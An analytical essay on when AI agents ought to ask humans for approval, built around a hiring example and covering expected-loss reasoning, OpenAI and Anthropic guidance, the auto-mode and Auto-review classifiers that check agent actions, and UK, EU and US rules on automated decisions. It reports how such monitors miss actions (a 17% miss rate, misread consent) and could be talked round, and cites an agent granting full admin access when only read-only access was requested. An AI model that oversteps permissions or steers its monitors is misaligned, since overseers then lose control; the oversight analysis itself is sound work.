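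A company could fix both problems by taking routine emails off the list and adding powerful permissions. If an agent is wrongly certain that it is right, it sets p at zero, and multiplication gives an expected loss of zero whatever the stakes. The handbook's rule would still make that agent ask about anything on the list. Software can also check a list without relying on the agent's estimates, and a manager can read it.

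Roitman suggests pausing a long task until the approval arrives. This lowers c because nobody has to watch the agent while waiting, but it doesn't reduce the time the reviewer spends reading.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI has written much of this view into its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added two principles for agents on 12 September 2025, after releasing ChatGPT Agent. Under these principles, the model should act within an agreed scope of autonomy, and it should control and communicate side effects.

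In the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a scope of autonomy sets out which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking, the model confirms the dates, the area for the hotel, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. After that single confirmation, it can make several reservations on its own. If it cannot finish within the scope, it must ask for a wider one, even when going further seems to be in the user's interest.

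The side effects in that version include direct spending, sending emails, deleting files and "expanding permissions to systems or data". A recruiting agent that opened an account for a new employee would therefore have to treat the new access as a side effect to control, even if the user had asked only for the employee to be ready by Monday. The model should prefer actions that are easy to reverse, especially those it can reverse itself. If asked to clean up a mailbox, for example, it should offer to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them. When the user's goals are unclear, OpenAI wants it to err on the side of caution by "minimizing expected irreversible costs", which is close to minimising p × (1 − r) × L.

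OpenAI also warns against asking too often, because repeated confirmations for trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". In the rule, each unnecessary question may lower q for the next one. Suppose approving dozens of rescheduled interviews makes an administrator less attentive, so that she catches 70% of wrong account requests instead of 80%. With the invented figures above, each account request then carries an extra $300 of expected loss. The 50-cent estimate for each email question didn't include this loss, so the case for letting the agent send those emails alone is stronger than it looked. Experiments are needed to find out how often real reviewers catch bad requests.

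OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) again expects agents to balance filling in details themselves with carefully controlling their effects in the real world. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarises the changes, which include clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. OpenAI also moved the principle on side effects from root level, which no developer or user can override, to user level.

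Under the October 2025 definitions, users and developers can explicitly override a user-level principle. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi reports that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, thought the move to user level made no practical difference given what users could already do, but thezvi regrets the move anyway. It probably does make little difference for someone rescheduling their own meetings. It could matter more in hiring, where the employer is the user and the applicant is not. The 2025 version told the model to favour approaches that cause little disruption to non-users as well as users. An employer who can waive the principle can also waive whatever protection it gave applicants, although OpenAI's separate usage policy still requires human review of high-stakes actions in employment.

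None of this guarantees that a model will behave as described. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated guidelines.

Anthropic relies less on specific rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, Askell and Carlsmith generally favour good judgment over fixed procedures. They treat excessive caution as having real downsides and write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". An agent that stops to ask about every email is unhelpful in this sense, so c is never zero. They also distinguish the people whose instructions Claude follows from those whose interests it should weigh, such as third parties in a conversation. If the second group includes job applicants, Claude should give the applicant's $2,000 some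 weight even though she is not giving it instructions.

But Askell and Carlsmith see a place for clear rules as well as weighing each case. They think such rules make most sense when errors would be severe, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. All three can apply to a request for an administrator account. Someone might tell the agent that the security team has already approved the access, and an agent that estimated p for itself might believe them. A rule that every such account needs an approval recorded elsewhere would be harder to get around.

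Anthropic also wants Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, for example when someone with the proper authority tells it to stop an action, even if Claude is confident in its own reasoning. An expected-loss calculation alone would let a sufficiently confident agent carry on. Anthropic rules this out because training is imperfect and a model could have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. Its estimates of p and L could then be wrong too, making the calculation least reliable when a person most needed to intervene.

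### When the numbers are guesses

Nobody knows p or L, but in many cases the answer stays the same across a wide range of guesses. With the other figures unchanged, the agent should ask about the administrator account unless the chance of an error is below 1 in 8,000, so the assumed 2% could be 160 times too high without changing the answer. For the email, the agent should ask only if the chance of an error is above 12.5%. The answer for the rejection changes more easily. Even if only the firm's loss counts, the agent should ask once the chance of an error passes 37.5%, which is less than twice the assumed figure.

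A consistent bias in an agent's confidence is more dangerous than a rough estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of the bias, and most of the models they tested overestimated their own accuracy. If an error costs four times as much as a question, an agent that overstates its confidence by ten percentage points will act alone whenever its true chance of being right is above 65%, instead of the correct 75%. At worst, this adds 0.4 times the cost of a question to each decision. If an error costs 10,000 times as much as a question, the same bias can add about 1,000 times the cost of a question. The higher the stakes, the less a company should rely on the agent's own confidence, which is a good reason to keep a fixed list for the most dangerous actions.

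Companies can also avoid estimating p by ranking decisions. *LEASH* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, where a weaker agent can hand its task to a stronger one. The designers choose roughly what fraction of tasks to escalate and set the threshold to match, so the uncertainty scores only have to put the tasks in the right order. A recruiting team with time for 20 questions a day could similarly have its agent ask about the 20 most uncertain cases. But a ranking by uncertainty alone would put a confusing lunch booking above an administrator account with a lower uncertainty score. The team would have to rank cases by the loss at risk as well, so it would still need L.

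"Wrong" can also be hard to define. Two sensible managers might choose different finalists, whereas the date in an email is either right or wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju avoid this problem by counting the human's preference as correct. In hiring, p would then be the chance that the agent disagrees with the manager. An agent could get p close to zero by copying the manager's habits, including any prejudice against applicants with career breaks, and under the rule it would then stop asking. The rule needs a standard of correctness that does not come from the person whose decisions the agent imitates, and such a standard may not exist for a choice between two good finalists.

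### When small decisions add up

If a company sends 10,000 rescheduling emails a year, asking a person about all of them would cost $5,000 and prevent about $800 of losses. Volume alone does not change whether asking is worthwhile, because the cost of asking and the losses prevented grow in proportion as long as the errors are independent and the losses simply add.

Rejections are different because one error can affect many applicants at once. If the scoring criteria wrongly penalise career breaks, for example, every applicant with a career break loses out. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the criteria contain such a flaw, and that it would lead to 40 wrong rejections costing the firm $50 each. A reviewer with an 80% chance of finding the flaw would prevent $80 of expected loss with one $15 check. Asking about the criteria is therefore worthwhile even for a firm that ignores the applicants'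 losses and would not ask about any single rejection. It also costs much less than the $5,820 needed to review 388 rejections.

Losses can also grow faster than the number of decisions. One permission might let an employee add a new supplier, and another approve payments. Each is fairly harmless alone, but together they let her invent a supplier and pay it. An agent that applied the rule to each request separately could grant both without asking. Similarly, five orders of $900 would each stay under a $1,000 limit that one order of $4,500 would exceed. To catch these cases, the agent has to calculate L from everything the employee could do, or everything the company would owe, once the new action is added to the earlier ones.

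## The view that people should set limits and review results instead of approving each decision

A head of recruitment can control an agent by deciding in advance what it may do, then checking its results and correcting its mistakes, without approving any of its decisions. People who hold this view think human judgment is most useful before and after the agent acts, and is mostly wasted on approving decisions one by one.

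A manager who spends one hour reviewing 400 applications has nine seconds for each. She could instead spend the hour on the scoring criteria, where one correction can help many applicants. Or she could review ten disputed rejections for six minutes each, with the applicant's own account of what went wrong.

The replacement for approval depends on what the agent is doing. When it runs a command or opens an account, a second model can check the step against limits people have written. When it makes a decision about a person, the employer can tell that person that a system made it and give them a way to challenge it.

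### The case against approving every action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts a task, which suggests they give plans more thought. Anthropic likewise says in *Trustworthy agents* that users most want to exercise judgment over the agent's overall strategy.

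The gap may have a simpler cause, since a plan contains many choices and a user can reject it over any of them. Still, a recruiter would probably learn more from one plan to "interview the top twelve and reject the rest by email" than from 388 separate requests to send an email.

Frequent approval prompts can also lead people to turn them off entirely. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The coding company Cursor shares OpenAI's concern about habitual approval. Gomes and McPeak cite it in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* as a reason for Cursor's own automatic check.

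*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use its agents, makes the general argument for this view. As Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises the findings, new users approve individual actions and interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns, while experienced users let it run and interrupt in about 9%. Anthropic concluded that requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would instead focus on whether people can effectively monitor the agent and intervene.

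The interruptions show that experienced users are paying attention, but not that they step in before the agent does harm. Intervening also works better for some tasks than others. A programmer can stop an agent halfway through a long task and undo its edits, but a recruiter who notices a wrong offer letter a minute after it went out is too late to stop it.

### How auto mode checks an action

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with an automatic check. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the order in which the software handles an action. The software first applies any rules that people have written to allow an action, forbid it or always ask about it, except the broadest "allow" rules, which would let the agent run almost any code. Next, it lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder, with a few exceptions. It sends nearly everything else to a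 classifier, a second model that decides whether the action may proceed.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the actions the agent has taken or proposes, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains that the agent might otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. Anthropic also withholds the agent's tool results to keep hostile text away from the classifier. As a result, if the agent proposes to cancel a particular job, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

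In the March design, the classifier worked in two stages. It first gave a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. The second stage ran only on flagged actions, and the classifier reasoned through each one before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%.

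The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and the share that the check missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as consent. The same error could occur with a recruiting agent, because an instruction to "sort out the new clerk's access" doesn't specify whether the clerk may change salaries.

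People set the limits by writing rules in ordinary language. Anthropic's configuration guide distinguishes hard denials, which block an action even if the user asks for it, from soft denials, which an exception or a sufficiently specific request can override. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history, but explicitly asking it to overwrite the history does. The built-in hard denial covers sending code or secrets outside the organisation. To do that, a person has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A company can add its own hard denials and require an approval prompt for chosen commands while auto mode handles the rest.

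By default, the classifier also blocks the agent from granting cloud permissions. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This hands the decision back to a person, but only if a user is there to answer. In an unattended run with no way to ask anyone, the action stays blocked and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

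A user can also set a limit in conversation, for example by telling Claude to wait for a review before deploying anything. The classifier then blocks deployments until the user lifts the limit. But it rereads the conversation at each check, so the limit can disappear if the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee. A head of recruitment who wants no offer to go out without her approval should therefore put that rule in the settings, not in a message to the agent.

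### Why OpenAI separates the checker from the agent

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Codex normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It has to request permission to do anything outside the sandbox. Auto-review sends the request to a separate agent, which considers what the user intended, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects.

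In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from its own use, Codex took 9,280 inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Overall, OpenAI says Codex stops for approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

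OpenAI separates the working agent from the reviewing agent because the working agent is optimised to complete the user's task, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewing agent only decides whether the proposed action should run. Keeping that decision separate also makes it easier for OpenAI to test and improve. Companies stop buyers from approving their own orders for a similar reason, but the comparison is imperfect because two models from the same developer may share blind spots that two employees would not.

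Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a security guarantee. Auto-review never examines what Codex does inside the sandbox, so the most far-reaching decision is where to set the sandbox's boundary. In the snapshot, almost 93% of the actions were settled by the boundary without review. A recruiting team could set a similar boundary by letting its agent read applications and draft rankings freely, but not send anything or open an account.

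### From an option to the default

Auto mode launched in March 2026 only on Team plans, and an administrator had to approve its use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, a change also reported in Hall's *PSA* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on those plans. Its documentation now lists auto mode as the default for terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, although organisations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

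The October change went beyond the published evidence, which Anthropic says applies only to Claude Code. A check that works well on programming commands may be less reliable for email or customer records.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, themselves. Some customers go further. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto says he checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails because he doesn't want Claude to act on his behalf when he communicates with another person. Anthropic presumably chose these customers because they like the product, yet they still want to approve some actions themselves.

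### The developer's interest in fewer prompts

Anthropic might exaggerate how little the approval prompts achieved, because it sells the use of its models and has an incentive to let them run with fewer interruptions. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, and users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes.

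Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic or from firms it hired. For example, the company examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But a model graded the sessions, and nobody assigned users to the two modes at random, so their tasks may have differed.

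Supporters can reply that Anthropic has published unfavourable results too, including the 17% miss rate. Its engineers wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Anthropic also has much to lose if its agent destroys a customer's database. These points are fair, but they support a narrower claim than "approval doesn't work", because Anthropic mainly compares auto mode with users who click through prompts, including the 1,053 paid testers in its largest trial. A company with few requests and a few attentive reviewers could do better by keeping those reviewers.

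### What a safety check cannot judge

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the feature, gives mass deletion of files, leaks of sensitive data and malicious code as examples. An unfair rejection resembles none of these. Suppose a recruiter tells an agent to reject everyone who scored below 64. The rejection emails destroy nothing and go to the right people, and the recruiter asked for them. A check built for dangerous commands would probably let them through, including the one to the applicant who ran supplies for a field hospital.

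Supporters might reply that the check only needs to keep the agent within its instructions, and that whoever wrote the instructions is responsible for them. This works quite well for access grants, because a classifier can compare the role the agent proposes with the access someone requested. It works badly for judging candidates. A second model that reassesses each applicant might notice a licence the first one missed, but it has no similar request to help it check whether someone would do the job well, so on that question it only adds another opinion. In hiring, supporters therefore have to rely on good criteria and on remedies for applicants.

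### The UK's alternative to prior approval

UK law now lets employers rely on such remedies. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation (UK GDPR) with Articles 22A to 22D. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change, in effect from 5 February 2026, as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An employer that provides the safeguards may now let a system reject an applicant without meaningful human involvement. The EU has not relaxed its rules in this way, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026).

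Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. A system may not make a significant decision alone if it relies even partly on such data, with two exceptions. The first is when the decision rests entirely on data that the person has explicitly agreed to let the organisation use. The second is when there is a substantial public interest and the decision is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. This could surprise employers. If a system reads whole applications and one mentions cancer treatment to explain a career break, the employer may need to show that the system did not use that information.

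Under Article 22C, the employer must tell the applicant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. According to *What are the ADM safeguards?*, draft guidance published in March 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, the information must concern her own case, including which factors contributed to the outcome, so a general privacy notice is not enough. She must be able to add facts that the system missed. The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and should have all the relevant data. The employer normally has one month to act on her request.

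The ICO also distinguishes human intervention, which comes after an automated decision, from human involvement in making the decision. An employer's spot checks of its system do not count as human intervention, because the applicant must be able to start the review.

Article 22D lets ministers define meaningful human involvement for particular cases and strengthen the safeguards, subject to Parliament's approval, although they cannot use this power to amend Article 22C. The rules may therefore become more demanding. They do not shift responsibility to the agent. When the ICO asked businesses in October 2026 for evidence about how they use agents, its director of technology regulation said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as reported by Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*

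### An admitted machine or a nominal reviewer

According to *When the computer says no*, by the law firm Blake Morgan, an employer can either have a person genuinely make the decision or follow the rules for automated decisions. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) describes the automated option as acknowledging that no person is meaningfully involved and adopting the safeguards.

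Setting limits and reviewing results is more honest than having a recruiter approve 388 rejections on a Friday afternoon. If the company says the recruiter made those decisions, the applicants probably won't learn that a system ranked them or that they can ask for a review. If it admits that the system decided, it has to give the applicant ranked 210th an explanation. She might learn that her job titles counted against her, describe her six years at the field hospital and ask a person to reconsider. The recruiter also no longer takes the blame for decisions she didn't make.

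An applicant can even have more rights after an automated rejection than after a human one, because Article 22C doesn't apply if a manager genuinely reads her application for 30 seconds and turns her down. Someone who thinks people should make hiring decisions could still object that every applicant should get a person's attention from the start, not only if she asks for it after an automated rejection. But few employers now give every applicant that attention.

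Reviewing only disputed cases can also save time. If 5% of the 388 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, a manager would spend just under ten hours on about 19 cases. Reading every application would take 33 hours, and the reviews would take longer than that only if more than about 17% of the rejected applicants asked for one.

An employer's contract with an AI developer may rule out this option even though UK law permits it. For example, an employer that used Claude to reject applicants automatically could have every UK safeguard in place and still breach Anthropic's usage policy, which requires human review. Anthropic argues against having people approve every action, but it evidently does not apply that argument to hiring.

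### If few applicants contest

The saving depends on few people asking for a review, which is also the main weakness of the approach. Many rejected applicants will not know that they can challenge a decision, or will put their effort into the next application instead. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers and found that they did not consistently make sure candidates could challenge decisions, and that many failed to give candidates clear information. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), which the ICO commissioned, drew on focus groups with 33 job seekers, who generally had a limited understanding of how automated decisions work. The group was small, but most applicants probably do not know much more.

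Applicants who contest a decision may also be the most confident ones, not the ones the system treated worst. Even a successful challenge can come too late, because the employer has a month to respond and may have filled the post by then. An employer could prevent this by sending its explanations before the interviews and keeping a few places open for applicants who win a review.

Supporters can point to protections that don't depend on individual complaints. Dechert reports that the ICO expects employers to test their systems regularly and review them for bias every month. The ICO's draft guidance adds that if reviewers often overturn decisions, the system may be faulty. A few successful challenges could therefore lead to better criteria for future applicants, but past applicants benefit only if the employer reviews their applications again.

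But a bias review looks for patterns across groups. It might show that applicants with career breaks do badly, but it would probably miss one unusual applicant whom the system assessed wrongly. A manager could look for such cases by reading a random sample of rejections. Reading 40 of the 388 would take more than three hours, and even if she found no mistakes, as many as 27 of the rest could plausibly be wrong. An employer that relies on these reviews should expect some good applicants to be rejected without anyone noticing. That also happens when a recruiter approves 388 rejections without reading them, but the applicants are then less likely to know they can ask for another look.

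## When has a person really made the decision?

An agent ranks 400 applicants for one post. The recruiter reads the top 20 files, picks 12 people to interview and clicks a button that rejects everyone else. She decided against the eight whose files she read, but it is less clear whether she or the agent rejected the other 380, whose files she never opened.

The field-hospital applicant at number 210 lost her chance because of her score. The company would probably say that the recruiter made the decision, because she clicked the button and could have opened any of the 380 files. But she never looked at them, so nothing in them could have changed her mind. The director who approved the scoring weights also influenced the outcome, but he approved them before anyone applied and knew nothing about the applicant.

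Recruiters skipped applications long before they had software to rank them, but a ranking already contains a judgment about each applicant. If this recruiter had read the first 20 applications to arrive and thrown away the rest, the order would have involved no such judgment. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), similarly says that a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. Rejecting 380 people by lottery would presumably fall outside that definition, although a good applicant might well prefer a sensible ranking.

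### What the UK regulator found

UK law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 report on recruitment, the critical question is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. If the person passes on the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate, the decision is automated.

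Most of the employers that the ICO spoke to thought their tools only supported decisions made by managers. Typically, a manager looked at "fit" scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. The ICO concluded that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied. The ICO also frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

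In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and shows the manager their answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may read some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager could see the answers and rejected the candidates manually. Human involvement must extend to every candidate, "not just those who score highly". On this approach, only eight of the 388 rejections the recruiter made with a single click were the recruiter's own decisions, and the other 380 were automated.

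The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* gives a second example that is even closer to the recruiting workflow. A tool emails rejections to everyone below a pass mark and ranks the rest. Managers interview the highest scorers, then reject the others by hand without considering every application. Both rounds of rejections count as automated, but the managers' final choice among the people they interviewed does not. A preset yes-or-no question, such as whether the applicant holds a required qualification, also doesn't count as automated.

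Under the ICO's draft guidance, the person should review the decision while she can still influence the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She also needs enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations, and should consider the data behind the decision. The ICO wants this review for every decision about an individual, so spot checks are not enough, and the employer should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. The director who approved the weights doesn't count, because designing a system happens too early to change any particular result.

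A manager can rely on data that a machine collected and still make the decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The manager made that decision because the manager judged whether the lateness deserved a warning. A fit score leaves much less to judge, because the software has already weighed the evidence.

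It is unclear how common the mistake is. The ICO drew on evidence from just over 30 employers, though Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026) reports that it also wrote to 16 organisations it thought were probably breaking the rules, and that they agreed to act on its recommendations. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely, so they at least knew that nobody was reviewing them.

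The guidance was still a draft in mid-November 2026. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version would follow in the summer. On 30 September, the Information Commission, a new body still known as the ICO, took over the regulator's functions, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In a report on advertising dated 13 November, the ICO (2026) described its work on agents and automated decisions as forthcoming. A planned statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, will probably not take effect until 2027. The regulator is collecting evidence about AI agents until 20 November to inform the code, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). The law already requires meaningful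 involvement, so employers are waiting only for the detail.

### The US government's principal-basis test

US federal agencies use a different test for their own hiring. Under rules from the White House budget office, a use of AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on one of several listed interests. These include critical infrastructure, information marked as sensitive or classified, and access to employment, so an AI agent's decision to grant access to classified records could in principle have such an effect too.

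Rejecting an applicant clearly has the required effect, so the dispute is about the first condition. In the memo of 27 August 2026, Kupor calls the inquiry "functional, not formal" and tells agencies to identify what in fact justified the decision. An official's own review justifies the result if she independently reviews the evidence and evaluates the reasoning before adopting the AI's work. If she approves the work without doing so, the AI output is the justification. Her signature shows that she had the power to reject the applicant, but it doesn't show what justified the rejection, because it looks the same in both cases.

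Kupor applies the test to seven common uses. All seven can avoid the high-impact label, but agencies must do more to show this when AI assesses individual applicants.

| Use of AI | Presumed high-impact? | Usually not a principal basis if |
|---|---|---|
| Draft job descriptions and announcements | Possibly | An official reviews, revises and adopts the draft |
| Draft qualification requirements, scoring schemes and interview questions | Possibly | Officials also validate the draft against the duties of the post |
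| Check applicants against minimum qualifications | Yes | An official reviews the whole application package and justifies the result from the original documents |
| Recommend rejections or explain why candidates match | Yes | The official also records an independent conclusion that cites the application |
| Score or rank candidates | Yes | An official can also trace each score to the adopted scheme and the applicant's answers |
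| Check the file before a final offer | Possibly | The AI only flags administrative problems, and officials verify them in the source documents |
| Analyse completed hiring in aggregate | Possibly | No decision about an individual depends on the analysis |

The recruiter's 380 rejections would fail because she didn't review the applications. Certifying the ranking as a whole would not help. Kupor thinks that when AI is the only scorer and nobody can check how it reached a score, the score is probably a principal basis even if an official certifies it. In addition to the official's own review, agencies should check the AI's accuracy by sampling its determinations, especially those that remove an applicant.

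An official who judges a case independently leaves a different record from one who only approves the AI's assessment. Suppose the agent's note on applicant 210 reads "no relevant logistics experience". If the official's note only repeats this, the AI has supplied the reason, and Kupor would treat the use as high-impact. The official might instead write that the references describe six years of running medical supplies, but that the post requires customs work and the application mentions none. This note cites specific evidence and a duty of the post. The applicant is still rejected, but an official can agree with the AI and still judge independently.

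Notes can mislead, though, because an agent could draft 380 of them with citations. A log of which files the official opened, and for how long, is harder to produce without doing the reading. If it shows 380 approvals in four minutes, she spent less than a second on each on average. Agencies could also have officials write down their view before they see the AI's recommendation. That would make it much easier to tell afterwards whose reasoning came first.

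An agency can still use an AI system labeled high-impact, but it must adopt a set of minimum safeguards, such as testing the system before deployment, or ask its chief AI officer to waive some of them. Agencies classify their own uses, and Kupor's memo urges them to adopt AI faster, so they have some incentive to conclude that their officials decide independently. The memo also gives applicants no rights they could enforce in court.

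Other governments are less strict about their own hiring. Australia's Merit Protection Commissioner's *Guidance material for using AI-assisted recruitment tools* advises public agencies to "minimise" decisions that screen applicants out on a single AI assessment and to involve people at different stages. An agency could follow that advice without having a person read every application, although it would remain accountable for the result.

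### When a score counts as the decision in the EU

Whether a person decided matters even more in the EU. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the system rejected the 380 applicants and no exception applies, the rejections were unlawful. In the UK, by contrast, an employer in the same position would usually have to provide safeguards.

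Employers will probably rely on the contract exception. In their 2018 guidelines, EU regulators accept that a company with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. A company with 400 applications, which a manager could read in 33 hours, has a much weaker case. Relying on consent is also doubtful, because applicants who want the job may feel unable to refuse.

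In the leading case on what counts as a decision, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a bank "draws strongly" on the score, even though the bank decides whether to lend. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that used personal data to calculate the probability that someone would repay a loan and sold this score to banks. A person whom a bank had turned down asked SCHUFA to explain the score, and SCHUFA gave only a general outline of its method.

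The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the rejected person would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank usually doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA, which does know, would not have to explain it. The German court that referred the case had also found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low, so a bank employee could sign each refusal without changing much.

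If the company bought its ranking from a vendor, the vendor is in a similar position to SCHUFA. The recruiter drew so strongly on the ranking that it determined the outcome for 380 people. Under the court's reasoning, the scores could therefore be decisions in their own right, and both the vendor and the employer might have to justify them. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A recruiter who regularly interviewed low scorers and turned down high ones would have a good argument that the scores did not determine the outcome. If the company built the agent itself, the gap that worried the court is smaller, but the employer still could not rely on a token review. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* says that routinely approving a system's recommendations is unlikely to be enough.

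Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, warned a company about a tool for scoring and ranking CVs before the company introduced it. The AEPD did so although, as Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* explains, the company called it a support tool and promised that a human would always make the final decision. The AEPD said the decision-maker must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion that the score has not predetermined. It did not find a breach, because a warning of this kind requires only a risk of one.

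*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects Article 22 with an €825 million fine on Uber. National Law Review describes what appears to be the same case, in which 171 people complained about an online platform. Its system deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, with no human assessment. The company also failed to explain this properly, and it can still appeal. Because no person was involved in the decisions, the case gives little guidance on how much a recruiter has to read. Regulators may soon say more about that. On 11 November 2026, the EDPB, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement in 2027. Each regulator can decide whether to join.

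### The EU AI Act applies even if a person decides

The EU's AI Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, so a company cannot avoid the Act by having a manager make the final choice. Annex III lists AI for recruitment or selection as high-risk, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

Article 6 exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they carry out a narrow procedural task or a preparatory task for someone's later assessment. The company might argue that its agent qualifies because it only does preparatory work for a manager, but a system that profiles people can never use this exemption. The GDPR defines profiling as the use of automated processing to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work. An agent that converted 400 CVs into the same format could probably qualify, but one that scored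 the applicants almost certainly could not.

Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell applicants that the system is in use.

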